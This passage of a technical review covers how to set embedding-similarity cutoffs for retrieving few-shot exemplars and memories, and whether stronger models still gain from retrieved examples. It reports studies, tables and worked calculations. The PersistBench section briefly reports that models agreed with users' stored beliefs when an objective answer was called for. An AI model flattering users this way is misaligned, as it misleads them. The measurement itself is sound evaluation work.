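### Cutoffs in published systems

| Study | Texts compared | Encoder | Cutoff | Basis for the choice |
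|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behnam and Wang | Query and turns of a conversation | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.3 | No reason given with the setting |
| Jena and colleagues | Query and passages of past conversations | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.4 | Test on 120 labelled queries |
| Sultan and Shahaf | Two verbs | msmarco-distilbert-base-v4 | 0.5 | Hand-labelled pairs |
| Sultan and Shahaf | Two short questions | msmarco-distilbert-base-v4 | 0.7 | Hand-labelled pairs |
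| Pulipaka and colleagues | Query and facts about a user | Qwen-3-8B-Embedding | 0 to 0.6 | Five values, tested to show the trade-off |

None of these cutoffs is for solved examples. Agent memories are closer to solved examples because they store past attempts at tasks, but their cutoffs vary just as much, from zero in two of MemQ's tests to 0.38 in the GAIA study.

Two of the systems in the table use the same encoder on the same kind of text, but their thresholds differ by 0.1. That difference is substantial, since in CALMem's tests 61 percent of retrieved passages were relevant at a cutoff of 0.3 and 74 percent at 0.4.

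### Labelling pairs by hand

Sultan and Shahaf chose their cutoffs by reading examples. They divided the similarity scale from 0 to 1 into bands 0.05 wide, drew 15 pairs of verbs from each band and labelled each pair as similar or not. They did the same for questions, for a total of 300 pairs of each kind, few enough for one person to label in a day.

They used the labels to estimate precision and recall at each possible cutoff. Precision is the share of pairs above the cutoff that are similar, and recall is the share of all similar pairs that are above it. A higher cutoff usually raises precision and lowers recall, so they chose values that balanced the two.

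The bands contain very different numbers of pairs, so the estimates have to account for this. In this invented example, nothing below 0.5 is relevant. The last two columns show the result of placing the cutoff at the bottom of each band.

| Band | Pairs in the band | Share relevant | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 8,000 | 20% | 29% | 100% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 2,000 | 50% | 58% | 48% |
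| 0.7–0.8 | 500 | 80% | 83% | 16% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 3% |

Precision at a cutoff of 0.5 is 29 percent. This is lower than the simple average of the four shares, about 63 percent, because most of the pairs above that cutoff are in the lowest band.

Fifteen pairs per band also give only a rough estimate. If 12 of the 15 are similar, the 95 percent interval for the true share runs from about 52 to 96 percent. This is precise enough to rule out a terrible cutoff but not to choose between 0.65 and 0.70.

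For exemplars, what annotators are asked matters more than how many pairs they label. They should judge whether the stored solution would help with the new problem, not whether the two problems look alike. The pairs are best drawn from exemplars that rank near the top for real queries, since the system would never retrieve the others.

### Testing cutoffs on held-out queries

Jena and colleagues started from 120 queries from real conversations instead of from pairs, labelled the relevant passages by hand and tried six cutoffs. CALMem returned at most five passages per query. The last column below is the product of the two before it, a rough estimate of the number of relevant passages per query.

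| Cutoff | Passages returned | Precision (%) | Relevant passages (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.8 | 54 | 2.6 |
| 0.30 | 4.6 | 61 | 2.8 |
| 0.35 | 4.2 | 69 | 2.9 |
| 0.40 | 3.8 | 74 | 2.8 |
| 0.45 | 2.9 | 78 | 2.3 |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 81 | 1.5 |

The 0.40 cutoff was chosen as the "knee" of the curve, and the estimates support that choice. Raising the cutoff to 0.40 removed mainly irrelevant passages, but raising it further quickly reduced the number of relevant ones. (A stricter cutoff cannot return more relevant passages, so the small rise at the top of the last column probably comes from multiplying averages.) However, the same 120 queries were used to choose the cutoff and to report its precision, so precision might be lower on a fresh set of queries.

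A cutoff can also fail almost completely on one kind of query without the average showing it. When a user asked for a ticket by its number, as in "find JIRA-1234", CALMem found it only about 5 percent of the time, because the identifier scored below the cutoff. When the user described the same ticket as the "auth expiry bug", CALMem found it about 55 percent of the time. Jena and colleagues suggest adding a keyword search for such cases.

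Precision is only a substitute for the result that matters, the share of correct answers. If k = 4 and similarity alone determines the ranking, a developer can measure that share for all cutoffs with a total of five runs per query. Raising the cutoff only removes exemplars from the bottom of the list, so each query has five possible prompts, containing 0 to 4 exemplars.

Suppose a query's four nearest exemplars have similarities of 0.82, 0.74, 0.61 and 0.48. A cutoff of 0.7 corresponds to the run with two exemplars, and a cutoff of 0.9 to the zero-shot run. Testing each query with zero to four exemplars takes five runs, or 2,500 runs for 500 queries.

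Small differences between cutoffs are hard to trust even with that many queries. Suppose 30 of the 500 queries come out right only with a cutoff of 0.4, and 20 only with a cutoff of 0.5. The lower cutoff leads by 2 points, with a standard error of about

√(30 + 20) / 500 = 0.014, or 1.4 points

so its lead could easily be chance. The best of many cutoffs will also tend to look better than it is. Choosing the cutoff on half of the queries and measuring its accuracy on the other half avoids this.

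### Scoring against a background set

Bachlechner and colleagues argue that a raw cosine cannot have a consistent meaning because it ignores how similar a text is to everything else. Their alternative, the surprise score, is the probability that a randomly chosen text from a background set would be less similar than the one in question. For the similarity between "dog" and another word w, they approximate it as

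surprise = Φ((cos(dog, w) − mean of w) / standard deviation of w)

The mean and standard deviation describe the similarities between w and all the words in the dictionary, and Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value. For "the", the result is Φ((0.852 − 0.811) / 0.020) = Φ(2.05), or 98.0 percent.

| Word | Cosine with "dog" | Mean | Standard deviation | Surprise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
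| Alsatian | 0.849 | 0.770 | 0.022 | 100.0 |
| furry | 0.833 | 0.780 | 0.021 | 99.5 |
| puppyish | 0.830 | 0.780 | 0.022 | 98.8 |
| potato | 0.850 | 0.805 | 0.020 | 98.7 |
| the | 0.852 | 0.811 | 0.020 | 98.0 |
| my | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.021 | 97.4 |

The related words now rank first. A cutoff of 99 percent keeps "Alsatian" and "furry" and drops the rest, though "puppyish" and "potato" score too close together for any cutoff to separate them by much. The 99 percent cutoff corresponds to a raw cosine of about 0.82 for "Alsatian" and just over 0.85 for "potato". A single surprise cutoff therefore gives every word its own cosine cutoff, which is stricter for words that are close to everything.

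The researchers tested the score by giving each text whichever label scored highest. Across five datasets, this raised average accuracy from 57.8 to 64.1 percent with sentence-t5-base, from 57.8 to 60.9 with e5-large and from 56.8 to 58.9 with gtr-t5-large. Much of the gain with sentence-t5-base came from film reviews, where accuracy rose by 20 points. Its average gain on the other four datasets was about 3 points. These tests rank labels, so they do not show how well a surprise cutoff would decide whether to include an exemplar.

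The choice of background set matters when selecting exemplars. Suppose the background set is the query's similarities to the whole pool, and the system admits exemplars in the top 1 percent. Even an off-topic query has a top 1 percent, so with a large pool the system would always include exemplars and never fall back to zero-shot.

It makes more sense to give each exemplar its own background of past queries. The surprise score then measures whether the new query is unusually close to that exemplar, and an off-topic query can score low against every exemplar in the pool. Bachlechner and colleagues classified texts this way, with labels in place of exemplars and documents in place of queries. The method needs enough past queries to estimate a mean and a standard deviation. For small background sets, Bachlechner and colleagues suggest blending the surprise score with plain cosine similarity.

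### Turning similarity into a probability

Zhu, Zhu and Jiao (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Caching via Embedding Similarity*, studied a related decision. A cache stores earlier prompts with the model's responses. When a new prompt arrives, the system has to decide whether an old response would answer it, which would save a call to the model. They convert cosine similarity into a probability that the two prompts can share a response:

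P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(similarity / λ − c)))

The scale λ controls how sharply the probability rises, and the offset c determines where. With λ = 0.05 and c = 14, for instance, a similarity of 0.70 gives a probability of 50 percent. Solving for the similarity turns any required probability t into a cutoff:

cutoff = λ × (c + ln(t / (1 − t)))

For t = 75 percent, the cutoff is 0.05 × (14 + 1.10), or about 0.755. A developer could fit λ and c to labelled pairs with logistic regression and refit them for each new encoder. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues instead set λ and c by hand and trained the encoder using labels from GPT-4.

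Their results show that rescaling an encoder's scores may not be enough. On a deliberately difficult set of prompt pairs they built from Natural Questions, an existing encoder had an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance. The formula stretches and shifts the scores without changing their order, so no choice of λ, c or cutoff could have helped. Training the encoder raised the AUC to 0.81. An AUC near 0.5 on a developer's own labelled pairs would be a reason to change the encoder, or the text it embeds, before tuning the cutoff.

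A system could also learn a separate cutoff for each stored item from its record of errors. Guaranteeing a low error rate for each one takes a lot of feedback, however. If an item passes its cutoff n times and never leads to an error, the 95 percent upper limit on its error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After ten successful uses and no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the error rate is still 26 percent, and getting it below 5 percent takes about 60 successes. The method suits a cache better than a pool of exemplars, because a cached response is either right or wrong for the new prompt, while the model can fail for reasons unrelated to an exemplar in its prompt.

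### When an exemplar is worth the risk

How likely relevance has to be depends on what a good exemplar gains and what a bad one costs. The following rule is an illustration, not a result from a published study. Suppose a relevant exemplar raises accuracy by g points over zero-shot, an irrelevant one lowers it by h points, and p is the chance that the exemplar is relevant. The expected change from including it is

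p × g − (1 − p) × h

which is positive when

p > h / (g + h)

With g = 6 and h = 3, the example is worth including if the chance of relevance exceeds 3/9, or one in three. With g = 1 and h = 3, the chance must exceed three in four. Under the invented probability curve above, these correspond to similarity cutoffs of about 0.67 and 0.76.

Under this rule, a cutoff that works for one model can be wrong for another, even with the same encoder and pool. A model that already does well without exemplars has little to gain from them, so g is small and the cutoff should be strict. If irrelevant exemplars also help, as exemplars from other tasks did with GPT-3, h is negative and it is best to use no cutoff.

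The same reasoning can apply to each exemplar within one prompt. The first often shows the model the output format as well as the method, while the fourth may add very little. If g is 6 for the first and 1 for the fourth, a system should accept a fairly loose match for the first and require a close one for the fourth, so a single cutoff for all four is a compromise.

The rule assumes that more similar examples are more likely to be relevant. A near-miss example breaks this assumption because it passes any reasonable cutoff, and the harm it does can be far greater than h.

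### What a strict cutoff costs

*PersistBench* is the clearest measurement of this trade-off, though it tests stored facts about users rather than few-shot examples. Each test case combines a question with 4 to 16 memories about an invented user. The assistant should use the memories in cases where they are relevant and ignore them in the rest. In one case with an irrelevant memory, a user asks for deep-sea documentaries, and the memory mentions that the user once nearly drowned while scuba diving and now fears deep water. Models tended to warn the user about the phobia instead of recommending films.

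Pulipaka and colleagues first filtered the memories by embedding similarity, with cutoffs from 0 to 0.6. They then tried having a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, decide which memories to retrieve for each question. The figures are average failure rates in percent.

| Failure | Cutoff 0 | Cutoff 0.6 | Without model filter | With model filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let an unrelated memory distort the answer | 50 | 0 | 50 | 31 |
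| Did not make full use of helpful memories | 20 | 97 | 19 | 27 |

The strict cutoff eliminated the first failure by nearly switching memory off. The model filter prevented less than half of these failures but lost far fewer useful memories. A third failure was agreeing with a user's stored beliefs when the question called for an objective answer. The strict cutoff reduced it from 88 to 14 percent, while the model filter made almost no difference. A stored belief about the subject of a question is relevant to that question, so a filter that checks relevance is unlikely to remove it.

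Which filter is better depends on how often the memories are useful. Treat the two failures in the table as equally bad, and let r be the share of questions for which the stored memories help. Going from a cutoff of 0 to 0.6 prevents 50 failures per 100 questions where the memories are irrelevant and causes 77 where they help, so it pays only if

50 × (1 − r) > 77 × r, which means r < 39 percent

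For the model filter, the figures are 19 and 8, and it helps overall if r is below 70 percent. A system whose memories help with half of its questions would therefore gain from the model filter and lose from the strict cutoff.

These percentages overstate how often either failure would occur in normal use. The researchers searched for cases that made models fail, and they counted an unrelated memory as a failure if it distorted any of three responses. For helpful memories, partial use also counted as a failure, and 78 of the 100 cases required more than one memory. If two memories are needed and each has an even chance of passing the cutoff, both pass only a quarter of the time. A few-shot prompt rarely depends on every exemplar, so a strict cutoff would probably do it less damage.

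The study gives the results for cutoffs between 0 and 0.6 only as a graph, so its results for the best compromise are less precise than those for the two extremes. A moderate cutoff might have done about as well as the model filter on the two failures in the table.

A filter of this kind also requires an extra model call. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for agents that can select tips by cosine similarity, which is fast and needs no model call, or with a model, which can take more of the task's context into account. The system can also filter by recorded details such as the type of task. If the task is writing an email, a label can exclude a tip about emptying a shopping cart in one step, whatever its similarity score.

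Another option is to leave every memory in the prompt and tell the model to ignore irrelevant ones. Pulipaka and colleagues found that carefully written instructions helped on average, but the improvement came mainly from two of the five models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three models' answers still often agreed with users' beliefs.

### Combining the cutoff with k

A cutoff matters only when it removes exemplars that are among the k nearest. In CALMem, with k = 5, a cutoff of 0.25 left an average of 4.8 passages, so k was usually the limit. A cutoff of 0.50 left only 1.8, and raising k would have changed little. Logging how often each limit applies shows which one to adjust.

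Sometimes neither lowering the similarity cutoff nor raising k, the number of items retrieved, helps. Behnam and Wang examined 18 memories that were needed to answer questions but that Mem0, a memory system for AI assistants, never retrieved. Their similarity to the query was between about 0.45 and 0.60, yet their median rank was 139 in stores that held 291 memories on average. A cutoff low enough to admit all of them would have admitted a large part of the store. Raising k enough to retrieve half of them would have used 138 places in the prompt.

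CALMem also adjusts k to the space left in the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. It retrieves up to five passages while the window is less than 60 percent full, up to three from 60 percent, up to two from 70 percent and none from 80 percent. The similarity cutoff stays at 0.4, so CALMem retrieves a passage only if it meets that cutoff and ranks within the current limit.

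### Choosing and rechecking a cutoff

The methods above fit together into a procedure for exemplars:

1. Fix the encoder, the pool and the text to embed, and remove any template that all the texts share.
2. Label a few hundred pairs of queries and highly ranked exemplars according to whether the exemplar would help. If the helpful ones do not clearly score higher, change the encoder or the embedded text.
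3. Collect held-out queries in roughly the mix that the system will receive, including some with no good match in the pool. Without these, the test will favour a cutoff that is too low.
4. Run each query with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k exemplars, and calculate the accuracy for every cutoff.
5. Choose a cutoff on half of the queries, preferably from a range where accuracy hardly changes. On the other half, compare it with zero-shot prompting and with top-k retrieval without a cutoff.
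6. Once the system is in use, record how many exemplars pass and how often none do. A sudden change in either figure is a reason to repeat the test.

The old cutoff is meaningless for a new encoder. Scoring the same unrelated pairs with both encoders quickly gives a starting value for the new cutoff. If 2 percent of the pairs passed the old cutoff, the new one can start at the value that 2 percent pass. Steps 4 and 5 are still necessary, because two encoders can score unrelated pairs similarly but related pairs differently. A new answering model doesn't change the similarities, but it changes g and h, so it also requires steps 4 and 5.

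A growing pool can weaken a cutoff even if nothing else changes. Suppose an unhelpful exemplar has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above the cutoff for a given query. If the pool contains N such exemplars and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999^N

That is about 10 percent for 100 exemplars, 63 percent for 1,000 and almost 100 percent for 10,000. With 10,000 exemplars, a system that once fell back to zero-shot for most off-topic queries would almost never do so. Agents that store every task they complete are especially prone to this, so their developers need to repeat the test as the memory grows.

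## Do today's stronger models still gain or suffer from retrieved examples?

Stronger models gain little from examples that show how to reason, and several models trained for reasoning do worse with them. Examples still help when they contain information the model could not have learned in training, such as a private format, a local labelling rule or how an unfamiliar environment works. Most of the evidence comes from models with 72 billion parameters or fewer. Few published tests give retrieved examples to the best commercial models of late 2026, so conclusions about those models are partly extrapolation.

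### A scoring error that flattered examples

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) retested worked examples on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, mainly using the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model families. In every prompt, including the zero-shot ones, they told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

Common scoring software for GSM8K ignores the boxed answer and takes the last number in the output. In one case, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the software took 12. Few-shot prompts scored higher because their examples ended in "So the answer is", which led models to end their outputs in a form the software could read. In a first comparison, the researchers corrected only the zero-shot scores by using the boxed number, and these overtook the few-shot scores. They used the corrected scoring throughout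 the later tests.

The examples needed very little content to fix the format. Under the old scoring, part of the benefit survived when the researchers replaced each question and its reasoning with "xxx" but kept the closing phrase. This benefit disappeared when they replaced the closing phrase too.

With the scoring corrected, the researchers tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, including the nearest, random ones and varied sets. For the stronger models, most of these methods did no better than zero-shot, and on MATH nearly all did worse. In tests with other numbers of examples, the rare gains were about 0.2 points. Very small or older models, such as Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, still gained significantly. This fits the earlier GPT-3 result, where the nearest examples added seven points on GSM8K.

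Better solutions helped somewhat. Examples written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max, two stronger models, generally beat the ordinary ones and occasionally beat zero-shot.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples. Their finding that scrambling the examples' words or blanking half of them rarely lowered accuracy much supports this, but their error counts are evidence against it. On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, Llama-3.1-8B got 183 wrong with no examples and 182 wrong with eight. It got only 91 questions wrong both times, so the examples fixed 92 answers and broke 91.

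A perfect selector, which included the examples only when they helped, would have scored 93.1 percent instead of about 86. No real selector could get near that, because any change to a prompt flips some borderline answers. Still, an average effect of zero can result from many individual effects that cancel out.

### When the dataset's style gets in the way

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found larger losses on GSM8K. They tested Mathstral-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and two more general models. Some prompts contained one to 16 random training problems with the dataset's own solutions. Others used the model's own solutions, provided the final answer was right. For prompts with exemplars, the table gives the highest percentage reached with any number or format of exemplars.

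| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Dataset exemplars | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Exemplars the model wrote freely | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |
| Exemplars the model wrote step by step | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Mathstral scored almost ten points lower with dataset exemplars than with the bare problem, while Qwen scored only one point lower. Llama scored 13 points higher with the exemplars, and a single sentence telling it to think step by step raised its score by 14. The paper's text gives 83.4 percent as Qwen's best score with dataset exemplars, but its full results include 87.6.

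Using the model's own solutions in the exemplars removed most of the loss, so the dataset's style is a more likely cause than the presence of exemplars. Pushkin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which exemplars guide the model but also require it to match a style and format that aren't its own. They drew the exemplars at random to isolate this effect, so their results don't show whether exemplars closer to the question would have made up for it.

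The same study shows that a scoring rule can badly mislead someone tuning the number of exemplars. With one dataset exemplar, Qwen scored 3.0 percent when a rule searched its solutions for the dataset's answer format, but 86.9 percent when a follow-up prompt asked for the final number from the same solutions. With 16 exemplars, the two scores were 81.1 and 84.5 percent. Going from one exemplar to 16 therefore raised the first score by 78 points but lowered the second by more than two.

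### Retrieved solutions and reasoning models

All three of those models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model in the current sense, one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers of reasoning models doubted the value of exemplars early on. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that DeepSeek evaluated R1 without the usual worked examples because it was concerned they could lower the model's scores. The Medprompt researchers reached a similar view in their 2024 follow-up, *From Medprompt to o1*. Few-shot prompting had helped raise GPT-4's score, but it lowered the performance of OpenAI's o1-preview.

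One possible reason was that the usual examples had been written for weaker models. Wang and colleagues tested this with a pool of 114,000 questions and high-quality reasoned solutions from DeepSeek-R1. For each query, they retrieved the solved questions with the most similar embeddings. The five reasoning models they evaluated had up to 32 billion parameters, and two had been trained on R1's output.

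Every model did worse with the retrieved solutions than with none. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, scores fell by roughly 6 to 16 points with one example and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, they fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three. These results are the most direct evidence against retrieval for reasoning models. But the only comparison was with zero-shot prompting, so it does not separate the effect of similarity from that of filling the prompt with long solutions.

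One of their cases is a clear near miss. The query was about a row of chairs in which no occupied chair may have both neighbours occupied. The retrieved example had a rule against adjacent pairs, and the model applied that stricter rule to the chairs. With two people and three chairs, the correct rule allows all three arrangements, while the stricter one allows only one.

Another example is less convincing. The query was about eight-digit numbers that use the digits 1 to 8 and are divisible by 22. The exemplar split the same digits into two groups with sums of around 18, and the model concluded that the digits in odd and even positions each add up to 18. Wang and colleagues treat this as a misapplied shortcut, but the conclusion is true:

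1. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11.
2. The difference must be even because the total is even, so it can only be 0 or 22.
3. A difference of 22 would need four digits that add up to 7, and the smallest possible sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10.

The real gap, by the researchers' own account, was that the model also overlooked the need for an even last digit.

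Their remedy has the model compare the two questions, note which techniques carry over, and then solve the new question with only those notes in the prompt, not the retrieved solution. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 from 34.0 to 48.0 percent and o1-mini's by 2.7 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so GPT-4.1's gain amounts to about four problems. The method also needs several model calls per question. It resembles the temporary guidance that worked best for agents in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

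Few-shot examples barely changed GPT-5's accuracy in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), where the model compared pairs of research ideas and predicted which would do better. With three fixed examples, one for each level of difficulty, accuracy went from 57.7 to 57.9 percent at low reasoning effort, from 59.6 to 59.0 at medium and from 61.1 to 60.4 at high. Models with 8 billion parameters did better than GPT-5 after training on thousands of labelled pairs, so the task had learnable patterns that three examples were not enough to convey.

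### What developers recommend

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* recommends trying a prompt without examples first for o-series reasoning models, such as o3, and adding a few if the output has complex requirements. It says the examples should match the instructions very closely, since discrepancies may produce poor results. *Prompt engineering*, a more general OpenAI guide from the time of GPT-5.5, still has a section on few-shot prompting and recommends examples that cover a diverse range of inputs. *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide to its current models, suggests only prompts made up of written instructions and gives no advice on few-shot examples.

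Anthropic remains more favourable to examples, recommending three to five for its Claude models. It advises making them relevant to the actual use and varied enough that the model does not pick up unintended patterns. Plain top-k retrieval helps with relevance but can select examples that are too similar to each other. These guides offer no measurements, so they are better evidence of what developers expect than of how much examples help.

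### Five examples or several hundred

Too many examples can cancel the benefit of a few good ones. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) gave seven models up to 160 examples of software requirements and had them classify requirements as functional (what the software should do) or non-functional (a quality such as speed or security). They balanced the classes in the pool and retrieved examples with TF-IDF, the word-matching method, which did better than embeddings or random choice for almost every model.

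On PURE, the larger of their two datasets, the models behaved quite differently:

| Model | Effect of adding examples |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B | Peak at roughly 5 to 20, then a gradual decline |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Levels off |
| Mistral-7B | Keeps improving |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Declines from the start |

Retrieval ranks the best matches first, so the later examples were also less relevant. The decline may come partly from this lower relevance and not only from the number of examples. In that case, a similarity cutoff would help by excluding the weak matches.

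The peak also depended on the task. When the seven models, all of them now old, sorted requirements into 12 classes instead of two, the two GPT models showed no significant drop, and DeepSeek-V3 improved notably between 120 and 160 examples. The small Llama and Gemma models declined sharply.

Model size alone does not predict whether examples help. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, which used 200 news articles and four topics, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 53 with no examples, 86 with one and 55 with eight. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 91 with none to 64 with two. Two examples can show only two of the four topics, which may have contributed to that fall, but two worked best for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini Flash Lite. A faulty parser had at first made the 70B model look even worse, the same kind of error that Cheng and colleagues found.

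Tang and colleagues note that *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that performance kept rising with hundreds of examples on datasets with many possible labels. As the prompts grew, retrieving examples had less of an advantage over drawing them at random.

Part of that shrinkage occurs because the retrieved and random sets overlap more as they grow. From a pool of 200, the nearest eight examples and a random eight share 0.32 on average, while the nearest 100 and a random 100 share 50. At 200, the two sets are identical. A long prompt is also likely to include at least one close match, however the examples are chosen.

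Whether this makes retrieval unnecessary depends on cost. In the GPT-4.1 experiment by Honda and colleagues, the whole pool took nearly 20 times as many tokens as eight retrieved examples. The two lines of work conflict less than they seem to, because hundreds of examples help most when there are many labels and the model handles long prompts well. PURE has two labels, which a handful of examples can cover.

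### Formats, conventions and unfamiliar environments

A strong model already knows how to solve a school mathematics problem, but it cannot work out that a particular insurer files water damage from a neighbouring flat under code K7. One past claim of this kind would show it the code. Choosing examples by similarity makes sense here because similar claims usually have the same code.

Tang and colleagues found a hint of this when they relabelled one dataset. With the original labels, which followed an older version of an international standard for software quality, GPT-4o's average F1 was 76. With labels based on the current version, it was 90.5, and all the models needed fewer examples to reach their best scores. The researchers suggest the new labels were closer to what the models had learned in training. The relabelled data also had nine classes instead of 12, which probably made the task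 easier.

Examples do not always help with specialised tasks, though. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026), models inferred students' learning styles from their conversations with an AI. Labelled examples made little difference to Gemini 2.0 Flash and sometimes lowered GPT-4o's scores. On one dimension, Gemini's accuracy stayed below the 64.1 percent it would have reached by always choosing the more common label. Perhaps the conversations held too little information about learning style for examples to help. Both models had already been superseded when the paper appeared.

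*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts on three recent small models across five kinds of task. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning (for AppWorld, it gave the basic rules), and the other contained three random successful solutions generated in advance. Each cell shows the score without exemplars, then with them.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Ministral-3-8B |
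|---|---|---|---|
| MiddleMatch (retrieval from a text) | 31.3 → 46.1 | 79.3 → 80.5 | 62.0 → 49.5 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 32.4 → 30.5 | 39.8 → 34.6 | 28.5 → 26.5 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.2 → 79.8 | 67.7 → 77.9 | 87.5 → 68.1 |
| HotpotQA (several look-ups) | 38.0 → 37.6 | 33.8 → 32.6 | 23.1 → 27.1 |
| AppWorld (long agent tasks) | 21.6 → 23.1 | 25.2 → 26.7 | 26.4 → 28.5 |

AppWorld was the only task on which all three models improved. The gains are small compared with the variation between runs, so the fact that all three improved is stronger evidence than the size of the gains. Instruction-following got worse for all three, so retrieved examples may be risky in prompts where detailed instructions matter more than the pattern in the examples. On mathematics, the two models with the highest starting scores got worse and the weakest improved. Ministral's 19-point loss shows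 that a successful solution written by a model can still do serious harm when used as an example.

Agents have gained more when the system chose their examples by similarity, as GPT-5-mini did on household tasks in the MemRL experiments.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that exemplars help in unfamiliar environments. The researchers placed a different fruit at each point of an invisible grid and gave the model a list of the fruits passed on a random walk. From this list and a few sample moves, the model had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given fruit. Each exemplar was a complete solved case with the fruits in different places, so the model could not just copy its answer.

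All three Qwen3 models in the main test were more accurate with exemplars, on all five grid shapes, and the gains levelled off towards 32 exemplars. Exemplars helped even when their grid had a different shape from the query's. The paper reports gains on nine models in total. Its tests covered the commercial models GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, with reasoning off or set low, which is as close to the current frontier as the published evidence comes.

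Matsutani and colleagues also tested what the open models represent internally. A simple probe could recover the layout of the grid from a model's internal activity equally well with or without exemplars, so the model had built a map of the grid even without them. When the researchers erased that map, predictions worsened more in prompts with exemplars. The exemplars apparently led the model to use information it already had. The researchers say other effects, such as learning to rule out candidates, also contributed.

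The improvement carried over to predicting legal moves in the board game Othello, choosing actions on websites, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with hidden rules. For websites, the examples came from sites other than the one in the query. The ARC-AGI result is weaker because the models solved so few puzzles that the researchers counted correct squares instead. Copying the input grid unchanged gets 51 percent of the squares right on the first version of the test and 57 percent on the second.

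These exemplars were useful because they showed how to get from observations to an answer, and none of them had to resemble the query in content. An embedding of the fruit list would mostly reflect which fruits it contains, so a strict similarity threshold could reject exemplars that help.

### What a smaller gain does to the cutoff

A smaller gain makes the earlier rule for including an exemplar, p > h / (g + h), harder to satisfy. If the loss h from an irrelevant exemplar stays at 3 points while the gain g from a relevant one falls from 6 to 0.5, the probability p that the exemplar is relevant must exceed 86 percent instead of 33. If even relevant exemplars lower accuracy, as they seem to have done for the reasoning models on AIME, g is negative and no cutoff helps, so the system should use zero-shot prompting for that kind of query.

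Stronger models may also suffer less from a bad exemplar. In the sentiment test by Qiu and colleagues, altered exemplars hardly affected the largest recent models. If g and h both fall to a sixth of their former size, the required chance is still one in three. But exemplars also cost money and time. Suppose a developer would give up c points of accuracy to avoid the extra tokens. The condition becomes

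p > (h + c) / (g + h)

With c = 0.2, the required chance is 36 percent when g is 6 and h is 3, and 47 percent when g is 1 and h is 0.5. The cost c barely matters when exemplars make a large difference, but it can decide whether to include them when they make a small one. Long reasoned solutions have the highest c, and on mathematics they have also shown the smallest g.

This changes what is worth retrieving. Almost any exemplar can show an output format, so one fixed exemplar or a clear instruction is enough. Searching for close matches is justified when the task depends on a private labelling rule. For general reasoning, a retrieved exemplar is better left out unless it is clearly a good match.

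A developer who changes the model has to compare few-shot with zero-shot prompting again, scoring the answers separately from their format and measuring the gain for each kind of query. Otherwise, if a system handles both insurance codes and arithmetic, the average gain could be zero, and the developer could remove examples that are still needed for the insurance codes.
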